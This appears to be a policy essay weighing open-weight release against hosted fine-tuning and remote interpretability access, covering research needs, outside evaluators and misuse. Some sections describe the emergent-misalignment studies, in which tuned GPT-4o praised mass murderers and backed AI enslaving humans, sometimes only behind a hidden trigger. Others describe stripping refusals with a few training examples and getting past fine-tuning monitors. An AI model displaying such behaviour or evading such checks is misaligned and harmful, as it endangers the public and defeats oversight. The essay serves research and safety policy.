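A lot of research needs neither model weights nor fine-tuning access. One team built a harder set of programming problems and compared 26 open and closed models on it. Another collected more than a million ratings and comments from GPT-4 as training data for other models. Miller and colleagues note that researchers who only want to prompt a model may prefer a closed one, because it is often better and they don't have to set up a computer to run it.

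Prompting can sometimes work almost as well as access to a model's internals. Researchers studying how well models judge their own certainty asked the models directly and compared repeated answers. Their results were not significantly worse than those of methods that use a model's internals. They still said that seeing the scores the model gives to each possible next piece of text would have helped. A host can supply those scores through an API without releasing the weights.

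### Safety research in 2023

Bucknall and Trager studied the same problem two years earlier, but only for safety research. They collected 66 papers, 30 from five AI organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and 36 that cited those 30. They recorded how the researchers accessed the models used in each paper.

| Research area | Model built in-house | API | Downloadable model | Mixture |
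|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (testing abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the alignment papers used an API, and almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning. At the time, outside researchers could hardly fine-tune closed models. In August 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that OpenAI allowed it only for its basic GPT-3 models, and that Anthropic and Google didn't offer it as standard. Evaluation papers used APIs much more, since most of that work only required sending prompts and scoring the answers.

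The models researchers used depended heavily on where they worked. Of the 37 papers from AI companies and laboratories, 26 used only in-house models. Of the 18 from universities, one did, while ten used downloadable models and five used an API. Miller and colleagues also found that universities contributed to 87% of the papers that needed weights and companies to 50%, with some papers involving both. This is partly because universities publish more, but researchers at a company such as OpenAI also don't need it to publish its weights in order to use them.

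Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all at universities, said access to suitable models often decided whether they took on a project. One said their laboratory had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to compare ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, but OpenAI's API offered only ordinary fine-tuning.

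Publishing the weights wouldn't have been enough for every project. One researcher wanted to study how fine-tuning changes behaviour, but found the largest downloadable models too expensive and complicated to train. Another wanted to know how models keep track of a made-up label, as when a user says that X will stand for sunflowers. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open-weight models whose internals the researcher could study were bad at it, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism in them.

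The weakness of downloadable models probably causes fewer projects to fail now. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The cost of training the largest models is still a problem.

Interpretability research needed the deepest access, but in 2023 researchers were doing most of it on toy models, some with a single layer. The people Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought their methods weren't ready for the largest models, so having the weights of GPT-4 might not have helped them much then.

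### Did those papers need the weights they used?

Miller and colleagues provide good evidence that researchers use weights for things that closed models' APIs don't allow. It is harder to say how much research would disappear without the weights, partly because of how they chose the papers. A doctor who fine-tunes Llama in the ordinary way has less reason to name it in a paper's title than an engineer who has found a new way to compress it. Ranking papers by citations probably tilts the sample further toward new methods, because methods that others can reuse attract citations. New methods are also what a fine-tuning service is least likely to offer. Miller's team sees no reason to think the papers it missed use models differently, which seems too optimistic.

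The lack of fine-tuning in the 129 papers on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3 may reflect what the companies offered more than what researchers wanted, because nobody can fine-tune a closed model until its developer allows it.

Miller and colleagues also based their assessment of fine-tuning access on one company's service, OpenAI's, which changed during their project. OpenAI halved the data limit from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes and added DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning. Miller's team still counted DPO, a common method in the papers it sampled, as work that needed weights, because the researchers hadn't had the option of using OpenAI's version. That is a fair description of the past, but some of those researchers could have used the API by 2025.

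If nothing else changed, OpenAI's decision to wind down fine-tuning would make more work count as needing the weights. Even the hospital's discharge letters would count once the service had closed, although the letters would be the same. If a host offered more features, many of these needs would disappear again.

The age of the models used matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a new one. Of the 258 papers, 49 used GPT-2, and the newest models in the sample came out in April 2024. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion weights and could probably run on one specialised chip or a small group of them. FlashAttention's inventors managed with a model that was already three years old. Someone working on a compression method today needs weights, but an existing model's may do just as well as a new one's. In the formula, that researcher's best alternative is the open-weight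 models already available, so a new release may add almost nothing.

Other researchers would gain much more from a new model. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. That result depended on starting from good models. Anyone studying an ability that only the strongest models have also needs those models. But they are often huge, and a university that can retrain a model with 8 billion weights may not be able to afford the hardware to retrain one with 405 billion.

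Researchers who can't get access may work on other projects instead. If a laboratory drops one project for another that is nearly as useful, the loss is only the difference in usefulness between the two. Neither CSET's count nor the 2023 interviews measured that difference. The 0.1-point gap between weights and fine-tuning access in the invented example could therefore be too large for researchers with good alternatives and much too small for those trying to invent a new training method.

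### Private data, offline use and cost

Miller and colleagues looked only at published research and warn that they can't draw conclusions about anyone else. That leaves out the hospital and most companies that adapt models for their own use. Commercial users may do more ordinary fine-tuning and less invention than the researchers in the sample, which would make weights less important to them. But they may also have reasons to hold the weights that rarely come up in research.

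Privacy is one reason for needing the weights, and it is why the hospital keeps its records in the building. Miller and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are a strong alternative to closed ones in medicine, where privacy concerns can stop people from sending data to an API.

Developers also need the weights to run a model offline, such as on a phone in a village without a reliable connection or on a ship. Besides the group that ran a version of Llama 3 on a phone, another group got compressed Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 1.5 models to run efficiently on two Xiaomi phones. A customer with fine-tuning access could train a model for the same job, but it would stay on the host's machines and be unusable without a network.

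Holding the weights also protects users when a provider changes its plans. Tessl points out that OpenAI's 2025 guide for businesses recommended fine-tuning as the "tailored option" about a year before the company began closing the service. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing power spent on them would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model and the copies stopped working.

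Researchers have a similar problem when they repeat old experiments. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove two GPT-5 chat models from its API on 10 August, which gave anyone who had published results on them about three months to run further checks. With downloaded weights, another laboratory can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

It is less clear that holding the weights saves money. Downloading a model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, but few organisations could train one. For most users, the alternative is to pay a host. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed complained that API charges mounted up when an experiment needed enough answers for reliable statistics. But Miller and colleagues note that some researchers may find a fine-tuning API easier to set up than their own computers.

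Whether it costs less to run the weights or to pay for an API probably depends on how much people use the model. If a computer able to run a small model costs $8,000 and lasts four years (both figures are invented), it costs about $5.50 a day, before electricity and staff time. A clinic that would spend $1 a day on an API would spend less by staying with the host, while a company that would spend $100 a day would probably save money by buying the computer, if the small model is good enough for its work.

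## How much of that work can be done through remote access?

Many researchers in CSET's sample needed the weights only because OpenAI's fine-tuning service lacked some feature. A host could add most of those features. It could accept more training data, extend a model's vocabulary, compress a model or average two models it already holds. The researcher could then test the result over the internet.

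But a remote customer still can't work offline or keep a model that the host withdraws, and usually can't hide data from the host. A host also can't let customers run any calculation they like and see the full result, because they could then print out the weights.

Between these limits, a host can offer five increasingly deep kinds of access: training on examples, reinforcement fine-tuning, training with the user's own loss function, reading activations, and editing activations.

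### Training on examples and with a grader

Supervised fine-tuning (training on examples) is enough to study how new data changes a model's behaviour. It exposes little more of the developer's property than prompting does, since the customer sees only outputs and a few training figures. The main commercial danger is that a rival trains another model on the outputs.

Reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers, lets researchers study what a model learns when it is scored only on results, including whether it learns to fool the grader. It also suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as mathematical proofs. The developer reveals little more of the model's design, but a customer may collect many graded answers, which are more useful to a rival than ungraded ones.

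Researchers may also want to change how the training uses the grades. The copy of the model that writes the answers and the copy in training can give the same word different probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* describes a standard correction for this. If the first copy gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.3, the word counts 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 times as much in the update. Researchers who want to try a different correction need to see both probabilities and be able to change the formula.

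### Tinker and the user's own loss function

Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a service called Tinker in October 2025 that gives users this control. Users write the training program and run it on an ordinary computer, while Thinking Machines does the heavy computation on its own clusters. The program calls a few basic functions, including one that computes how the weights should change for a batch of examples, one that applies the change, and one that generates text from the updated model. Users can therefore decide what happens at every step of training, which they can't do when they upload a file to OpenAI and wait for the result.

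Researchers can also write their own loss function. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how they can do this without receiving the weights or sending the function to the host. In one example, a researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question about the capital of France and wants to train it only on its choice among the four answer letters, ignoring everything else it might have written.

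Suppose the model gives London's letter a probability of 0.10, Paris's 0.20, Berlin's 0.06 and Madrid's 0.04 (these numbers are invented). The host sends the logarithms of these probabilities to the researcher's computer. Paris has 0.20 out of a total of 0.40, or half, so the loss is −ln(0.5), about 0.69. The researcher's computer then calculates how the loss would change if each logarithm rose slightly:

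| Answer | Probability | Share of the four | Effect on the loss of raising its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Berlin | 0.06 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Madrid | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

The researcher's computer sends the four numbers in the last column back to the host. For each weight being trained, the host works out how a small change would affect each logarithm, multiplies each effect by the corresponding number and adds the results. By the chain rule of calculus, the total is exactly the gradient the host would have got by running the researcher's formula itself. The extra pass through the model increases the computation by half, and the step can take up to three times as long.

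The preference-tuning formula that researchers at Virginia and Princeton invented would fit this arrangement, because it needs only the model's probabilities for pairs of answers. So Tinker removes much, but not all, of what was perhaps the strongest reason for having the weights. Tinker users never receive the model's activations, so their loss functions can't penalise patterns in them. Tinker also trains only LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons, so it wouldn't have been much use for inventing prefix-tuning or adding Chinese characters to a vocabulary.

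For the developer of a closed model, the main new risk would come from revealing the probabilities. Researchers have used them to work out the size of a model's internal layers, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Tinker also lets customers download their trained adapters. An adapter does nothing without its model, but its dimensions would reveal those of the layers it attaches to, so a cautious developer might keep it on the server.

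Redwood Research welcomes the design in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* because users can do most common kinds of training without direct access to the model. The design is also efficient, since the host can process many customers' adapters together on one copy of the base model. At least one other company, Fireworks AI, has adopted the approach, and its *Loss Functions* describes nearly identical calls. According to BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product*, early on a Princeton group used Tinker to train theorem provers and a Stanford group used it to train a chemistry reasoning model.

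But Tinker began with open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, and when Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026, it published the weights as well as offering the model on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company has shown that a host can run a customer's training method remotely, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic would let strangers do this to their best models.

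### Reading and editing activations remotely

In 2023, one researcher told Bucknall and Trager that interpretability needed full access to a model's code, and that "in the future maybe we can fit this stuff behind an API". The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research facility based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, now lets researchers do this work on open-weight models through an API. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the facility and NNsight, the library researchers use to write their experiments.

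Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. With NNsight, the researcher writes a short program as if the model were on their own computer. The program runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations at the twentieth layer. It then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that layer probably carries information about the city. NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

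Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, because each experiment changes the model only for its own run. NDIF has hosted Llama 3.1 405B this way. For a university without the hardware to run a model that size, remote access can be more useful than permission to download the weights.

Researchers can read a model's activations to look for signs that it is, for instance, lying or holding back on a test. They can edit the activations to check whether a pattern they have found causes the behaviour. Reading and editing activations together cover much of the work on model internals in CSET's sample.

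Letting users read all of a closed model's internal values would expose much more than showing them probabilities. Many of a model's calculations multiply inputs by weights and add the results. Suppose a calculation has two inputs and two unknown weights. If inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, and inputs of 3 and 1 give 9, the weights must be 2 and 3. A calculation with 10,000 inputs has 10,000 unknown weights, but each word or part of a word the model processes supplies another equation, so a long article could supply enough. Rounding and the model's other operations complicate this, but a host that returned every internal value on request would gradually reveal the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues also warn that access to activations and gradients could let an evaluator recover parts of a model.

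NDIF doesn't have this problem, because anyone can download the models it hosts. A developer with a closed model would have to restrict what leaves the server, for example by capping the volume, or by training a detector on the activations and returning only its results. Editing may reveal less of the design than reading does, because a researcher can switch off part of a model and watch the effect without seeing the original values. One person Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought researchers could map where a model processes a fact without seeing the values, but another thought any such service would reveal the number and size of the model's parts.

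Editing carries a different risk, because a user who can suppress parts of a model may also be able to suppress its refusals. The host would then have to rely more on its external safeguards.

### A discovery made through an API

Some surprising recent safety research needed only the most limited kind of fine-tuning access. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o, then one of the company's leading closed models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

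They expected the model to write insecure code, and it did. But its answers also changed on subjects unrelated to programming. When asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes praised mass murderers, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Another language model scored the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

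To find out what caused the change, Betley's team trained other copies of GPT-4o on altered data. Copies trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did copies trained on the same kind of insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, and the apparent intention to deceive the user seems to matter. In another version, the code was insecure only when the prompt contained a particular marker. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present, so someone testing it without the marker would have missed the problem.

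The team also tried open-weight models, and the effect appeared in some of them, but more weakly. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the rate was around 5%, and many of the answers made no sense. A group working only with open-weight models might have dismissed that as noise, so access to a strong closed model probably made the discovery easier.

Through the API, researchers could see that GPT-4o's behaviour had changed but not what had changed inside the model, so follow-up studies needed access to a model's internals. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used other harmful training data, such as bad medical advice, to produce the effect much more reliably in open-weight models. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, up from 67% coherent in the earlier open-weight version. They also produced the effect in a model with only half a billion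 weights, and with an adapter small enough to study in detail.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025), much the same group then used Qwen2.5-14B to look for the cause. They compared activations during misaligned and aligned answers and found a direction (a fixed pattern across the activations) that separated the two. When they removed this direction from models trained on different harmful data, much of the misaligned behaviour disappeared. The work required reading and editing activations, which a service like NDIF could in principle provide.

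Only OpenAI could do the equivalent work on GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched the model's activations and found a pattern associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a misaligned model's behaviour. Outsiders can test the same idea on Qwen, but they can't check what OpenAI reports about the inside of GPT-4o.

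OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but researchers who already know about emergent misalignment can still study it quite well on open-weight models. The greater loss is the chance to discover other effects like it in models that nobody can download. Outsiders will also struggle to check whether newer closed models are prone to emergent misalignment. That matters less to customers once they can't fine-tune those models, but developers will keep training them, and an accident in the developers' own data could have similar results.

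Even an open fine-tuning service may block this kind of research. Betley's team deliberately trained a model on bad behaviour, which a host's screening is meant to prevent. The host can't easily tell a safety researcher from a malicious user unless it knows who the customer is and why they want the data.

### Access for outside evaluators

Developers already make exceptions for outsiders they trust, particularly those who test a new model for dangerous abilities before its release. Charnock and colleagues sort this access into three levels, each of which includes the one before:

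| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompt it, including versions without refusal training; read its full reasoning; switch off filters | Current best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on unscreened data; change how it picks words; see probabilities and the filters' responses | Some developers had offered parts of this |
| AL3 | Read and edit activations; see gradients; use their own loss function; inspect the filters | No outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model |

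The levels also cover how much time the evaluators get and what the developer discloses about the model, such as how it chose the training data. Charnock and colleagues base them partly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term.

Deeper access can show evaluators a model's probabilities, which helps them find rare but dangerous choices. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing a dangerous option from a list, an evaluator who can only collect answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it chosen in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the figure directly. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when prompted. Evaluators with only AL1 access would find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger like the one in Betley's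 experiment, even if they had the training data.

The length of access can matter as much as its depth. The EU code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could hardly design a new experiment on the model's activations in that time.

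Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without much security risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) look more closely at that risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their project, which Google supported, considered only closed models and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies.

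Their matrix rates each kind of access low, medium or high for dangers such as theft of the model or accidental leaks. Prompting rates high only for getting round safeguards. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft and accidental leaks. Changing them rates high for tampering, getting round safeguards, harmful use and access that continues after it should have ended, which makes it the riskiest overall.

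Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative, and their categories are too broad to show what a remote service could safely offer. "Reading" covers both copying the weights and looking at a few activations on the developer's server, though only copying gives the evaluator a working model. "Changing" covers both permanent changes to the weights and edits that last for one run. A developer could allow the milder form of each. A lower access level can also carry more risk than a higher one. A version of the model without refusal training belongs to AL1, yet it could be more useful to a dishonest evaluator than a month of reading activations.

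Many of the precautions that Hurel and colleagues recommend are ordinary computer security, such as logins that expire automatically, secure environments that data can't leave, and records of what each evaluator did. These work much better when the model stays on the developer's machines. In February 2023, Meta distributed LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Once one recipient leaks the weights, vetting the others no longer controls who can get the model. A stolen login is also dangerous, but the developer can cancel it.

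### The costs of vetted access

Vetted remote access seems to offer most of the research benefit of publishing weights with little of the harm, but the size of that benefit depends on how many researchers it admits. In the original invented example, publishing the weights has a net value of 90 points. Suppose a vetted service admits no misusers and gives each researcher the same 0.3 points of benefit as the weights would. With 50 researchers it produces only 15 points, and it would need 300 to match publishing the weights. For the more dangerous model in that example, publishing the weights has a net value of -10 points, so even the service with 50 researchers does better.

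A small programme may still be right for dangerous-capability tests, since a few skilled evaluators can inform a decision that affects everyone. It works less well for open-ended research, where the value of a proposal is hard to judge in advance. Someone choosing applicants in 2024 might not have picked a proposal to train a model on insecure code and then ask it about philosophy. A developer is also likely to favour established institutions, because their staff and security are easier to check. That leaves out independent researchers and people in countries whose universities the developer doesn't know.

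Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide who gets access, with the most sensitive kinds of access reserved for the most trusted researchers. They acknowledge that someone still has to decide what counts as research and what makes an applicant trustworthy. In 2026, Hurel and colleagues still found access decisions "ad hoc", with no shared international standard.

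Developers also have a conflict of interest. A company can refuse a critic, or approve a project and then not renew it after an embarrassing result. Fear of losing access might itself make researchers more careful about what they publish. Confidentiality agreements can have the same effect, and Bucknall and Trager note that researchers who rely on secret details of a model may be unable to publish some of their findings. Independent selection of researchers and legal protection for those acting in good faith would help, but neither would force a company to build the service, so interpretability researchers would still need someone to provide the tools for reading and editing activations.

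Even if a company never refuses a researcher's requests, it may retire the model the researcher is studying. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers keep old versions available for research, but keeping them running costs money. A developer could promise to restart a retired model for approved experiments, or leave a copy with a trusted institution that would run it for researchers. The second option would protect researchers if the company lost interest or went out of business, but it would also create another place from which someone could steal the weights.

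## How does removing safeguards differ between the two?

Some researchers want deeper access to change a model in ways its developer never planned. A criminal may want the same access to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Both weight access and fine-tuning access can allow this. They differ in how many attempts a person gets, who can see those attempts, and which safeguards still apply when someone uses the altered model.

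### Why refusals are fragile

Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. By then it has learned from a vast body of text that may include chemistry, medicine and computer security. If the people rating its answers prefer a refusal to instructions for a bomb, training on those ratings makes the model refuse more often, but most of what it learned about chemistry stays in the weights. Undoing the refusal is far less work than teaching the model chemistry, because it only requires changing which of two answers the model tends to give.

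In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's API and Meta's Llama-2-Chat using its downloadable weights. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that ten harmful examples were enough to make both models respond to most harmful requests. The training cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API.

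The tuned models complied with requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although Qi's team had never trained them on those tasks. The team concluded that fine-tuning had mostly exposed existing behaviour. That seems right, but the brief covers only whether the models complied, not whether their instructions would have worked. Developers can reduce what an attacker could expose by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data.

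Refusals can also weaken by accident. Qi's team trained the models on popular datasets with nothing harmful in them, and the models still became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after harmful training. This is probably because ordinary training data consists of people asking for things and getting them. The hospital's discharge letters, for example, include no refusals. Training on them could produce a model that writes good letters but refuses fewer harmful requests, and the hospital might never find out because its staff don't make such requests.

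*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well safeguards survive tampering, points out that evaluators often test only the original model. Any loss of safeguards can then pass from one organisation to another. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a supply-chain risk in which organisations take fine-tuned models from public websites and use them without repeating the original safety training. A hospital that tunes a model through OpenAI gets a safety test automatically, while a hospital with the weights has to arrange its own.

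### From the training file to daily use

A fraud gang that has a model's weights can train it to write malware and scam messages without anyone else seeing the training examples, but to use a hosted service it has to upload them. Microsoft stops a training job when it finds harmful content above a set severity, and it tells the customer which kinds of harm it found, such as violence or self-harm.

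A gang with the weights can train the model with any method for as long as its hardware lasts. A hosted customer can use only the methods the host offers, and the host can exclude its strongest models from fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, for instance, lists o4-mini as the only model customers can train with that method. Each hosted attempt can also leave a record under the customer's account, which gives investigators somewhere to start, though it doesn't always identify the customer because criminals can open accounts with stolen details.

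A gang that has the weights can test its own copy to see whether the refusals are gone, and keep the best of several attempts. When customers have only fine-tuning access, Microsoft and OpenAI test the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

The gang with the weights can then run its model without external safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and account checks that a host runs around a model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes what a host can do at this stage. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It can also hold back an answer while it runs more checks, or block one user of a customer's app without blocking the customer.

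This procedure has gaps. OpenAI recommends that customers attach an identifier to each of their users but doesn't require it, and it relies on customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The blocks on individuals currently target suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a gang writing scam messages might not trigger them. The procedure covers GPT-5 and later models, which OpenAI's public fine-tuning service doesn't offer. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but that doesn't establish that these models get the same treatment in daily use.

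Screening also blocks innocent customers. In a forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a copy of GPT-4.1 mini tuned to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then reran an older job with the same data and settings, and the resulting model failed too, although the original had passed. A reply explained that OpenAI had issued an update and suggested waiting a day or two. Another customer complained in *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI had rejected clean data without explaining why, though outsiders can't check whether the data was clean. Stricter checks will probably bring more complaints like these, and some of the 400 researchers who could use the service in the invented example will give up.

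### Are the two equally risky?

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that publishing a model tends to be riskier than offering it through an API. On this view, a host can monitor what its customers do to a model, but once the weights are public, people can get round the safeguards and fine-tune the model on their own computers "without oversight". Tests on the original model may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do later. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, malicious users have good reason to keep the old one.

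Stanford HAI drew nearly the opposite lesson from Qi's experiments. It found that bypassing trained-in safeguards was "just as easy and affordable" for a closed model as for an open one, and concluded that closed models that users can fine-tune are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". It therefore argued that policymakers should spend less effort distinguishing open models from closed ones and more overseeing how people use them.

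Qi's experiments support the first of these claims better than the second. They showed that a few examples could remove refusals from either kind of model. They also showed that OpenAI's external safeguards were weak at the time, because Qi's team got the harmful answers through OpenAI's own API. But OpenAI had launched the service only a couple of months earlier. A short experiment can't show whether OpenAI would have closed the account of someone who asked for malware every day for a month, and the overall risk depends on that as well as on how easily refusals can be removed.

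OpenAI will switch off the fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026, including any that no longer refuse harmful requests, but Llama-2-Chat without refusals will keep working for anyone who has the files. Withdrawing a model is a slow remedy if the company waits for its ordinary retirement date. This switch-off comes three years after the experiment, which is long enough for a fraud gang to make heavy use of a tuned copy.

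*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) takes the Stanford argument further. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting weights "misses the target" because attackers can exploit fine-tuning on any model that allows it, including most commercial ones. Gomes accepts that withholding weights closes one route to safeguard removal, but thinks it leaves this more basic weakness in place. Restrictions may also push people towards informal suppliers and foreign providers, who face less oversight.

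This is a good objection to a policy that forbids publishing weights but lets hosts fine-tune anything for anyone. It is weaker against restricting weights in general, because a host can fix or close a bad fine-tuning service, which nobody can do to weights that are already public. OpenAI is closing its service, and customers can probably no longer tune any Claude model, so the claim about most commercial models was already becoming less true when Gomes made it in April 2026.

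Gomes favors putting controls into the chips that run AI. The EU's rules place duties on people who modify a model only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing refusals takes too little computing power to count. But under the first rule Gomes proposes for the new chips, they would record only training runs above a set amount of computation, so they would not record safeguard removal either unless that threshold were extremely low. Older chips without the controls would also stay in use for years.

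### What the 2025 failures leave standing

Hosts added defences to their fine-tuning services, but researchers kept finding ways past them. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that checks which judge training examples or requests one at a time are fundamentally limited. They got past OpenAI's defences and a stricter monitoring system of their own. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model can be dangerous even if its training file looks harmless and it passes its safety tests.

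A host therefore can't rely on catching a skilled attacker before the tuned model goes into use, but it can limit the number of attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a file check and a safety test each stop half of a gang's attempts, so that a quarter get past both. With ten attempts, the gang has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If the host closes the gang's account after three attempts, the chance falls to 58%, and the gang has to find a new identity to continue. Someone with the weights can try as often as they like, and each failure uses only time and electricity.

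The host can also look for patterns across many requests. Davies and colleagues showed the limits of judging items one by one, but a customer's whole history may still reveal misuse. If the host has a 5% chance each day of noticing a misused model, the gang has only about a 21% chance of keeping it for 30 days. But this assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others, and a gang that has found a way to make its requests look ordinary may escape notice every day.

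Filters at the point of use have a similar weakness. A host can monitor a model's inputs, internal computations, written reasoning and outputs. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that such tools can prevent many harms, but that attackers can sometimes defeat several layers of safeguards by designing an attack against each one.

Detecting misuse late can still prevent a lot of harm. In the original invented example, four misusers got past the host's checks and did 3 extra points of harm each, for a total of 12. If 12 misusers got through but the host cut each of them off after 1 point, the total would still be 12. Counting successful attacks would make the second service look three times worse, although the harm is the same.

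The remaining option is to withdraw the whole service. OpenAI will close self-serve fine-tuning to its last customers in January 2027, which will stop attackers from making new tuned models there, though OpenAI gives no safety reason for the decision. The hospital will lose the service along with the fraud gang. A host could avoid cutting off the hospital by keeping fine-tuning open to vetted customers.

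### Defences inside the weights

A developer who publishes weights can't rely on any of these controls, so researchers have tried to build resistance into the model itself. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 such defences and sorted them by their main aim. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn, but are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, so that it is useless to the attacker.

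Several of the defences work by rehearsing an attack. The developer runs a short simulated attack on a copy of the model, and then trains the original to reduce this total:

*ordinary error + λ × penalty for how the copy behaves after the attack*

The ordinary error rises when the model answers harmful requests or does badly on normal tasks. The number λ sets how much the rehearsed attack counts. The developer can penalize the model for giving harmful answers after the attack, which trains it to keep refusing, or for remaining useful, which trains it to break down.

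The developer has to choose the rehearsal before releasing the model, but the attacker then chooses how long to train. Zloczower's team tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four open-weight models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each, and trained each defended model on harmful examples at three settings, for a total of 72 runs. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone making a harmful request, and measured general ability with 600 questions.

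In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). On Llama 3.1 at the strongest setting, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the model with no added defence finished at 0.528.

Other runs at the strongest setting turned out differently:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
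|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never rose above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Llama 2 made the model both more harmful and more capable. The attack on Qwen3 was much less successful, because the model's final capability score was close to 0.25, which is what guessing would earn on four-option questions.

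VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low at all three settings. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr had an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. Few developers would publish a model that had lost about a third of its score when a rival's is free to download.

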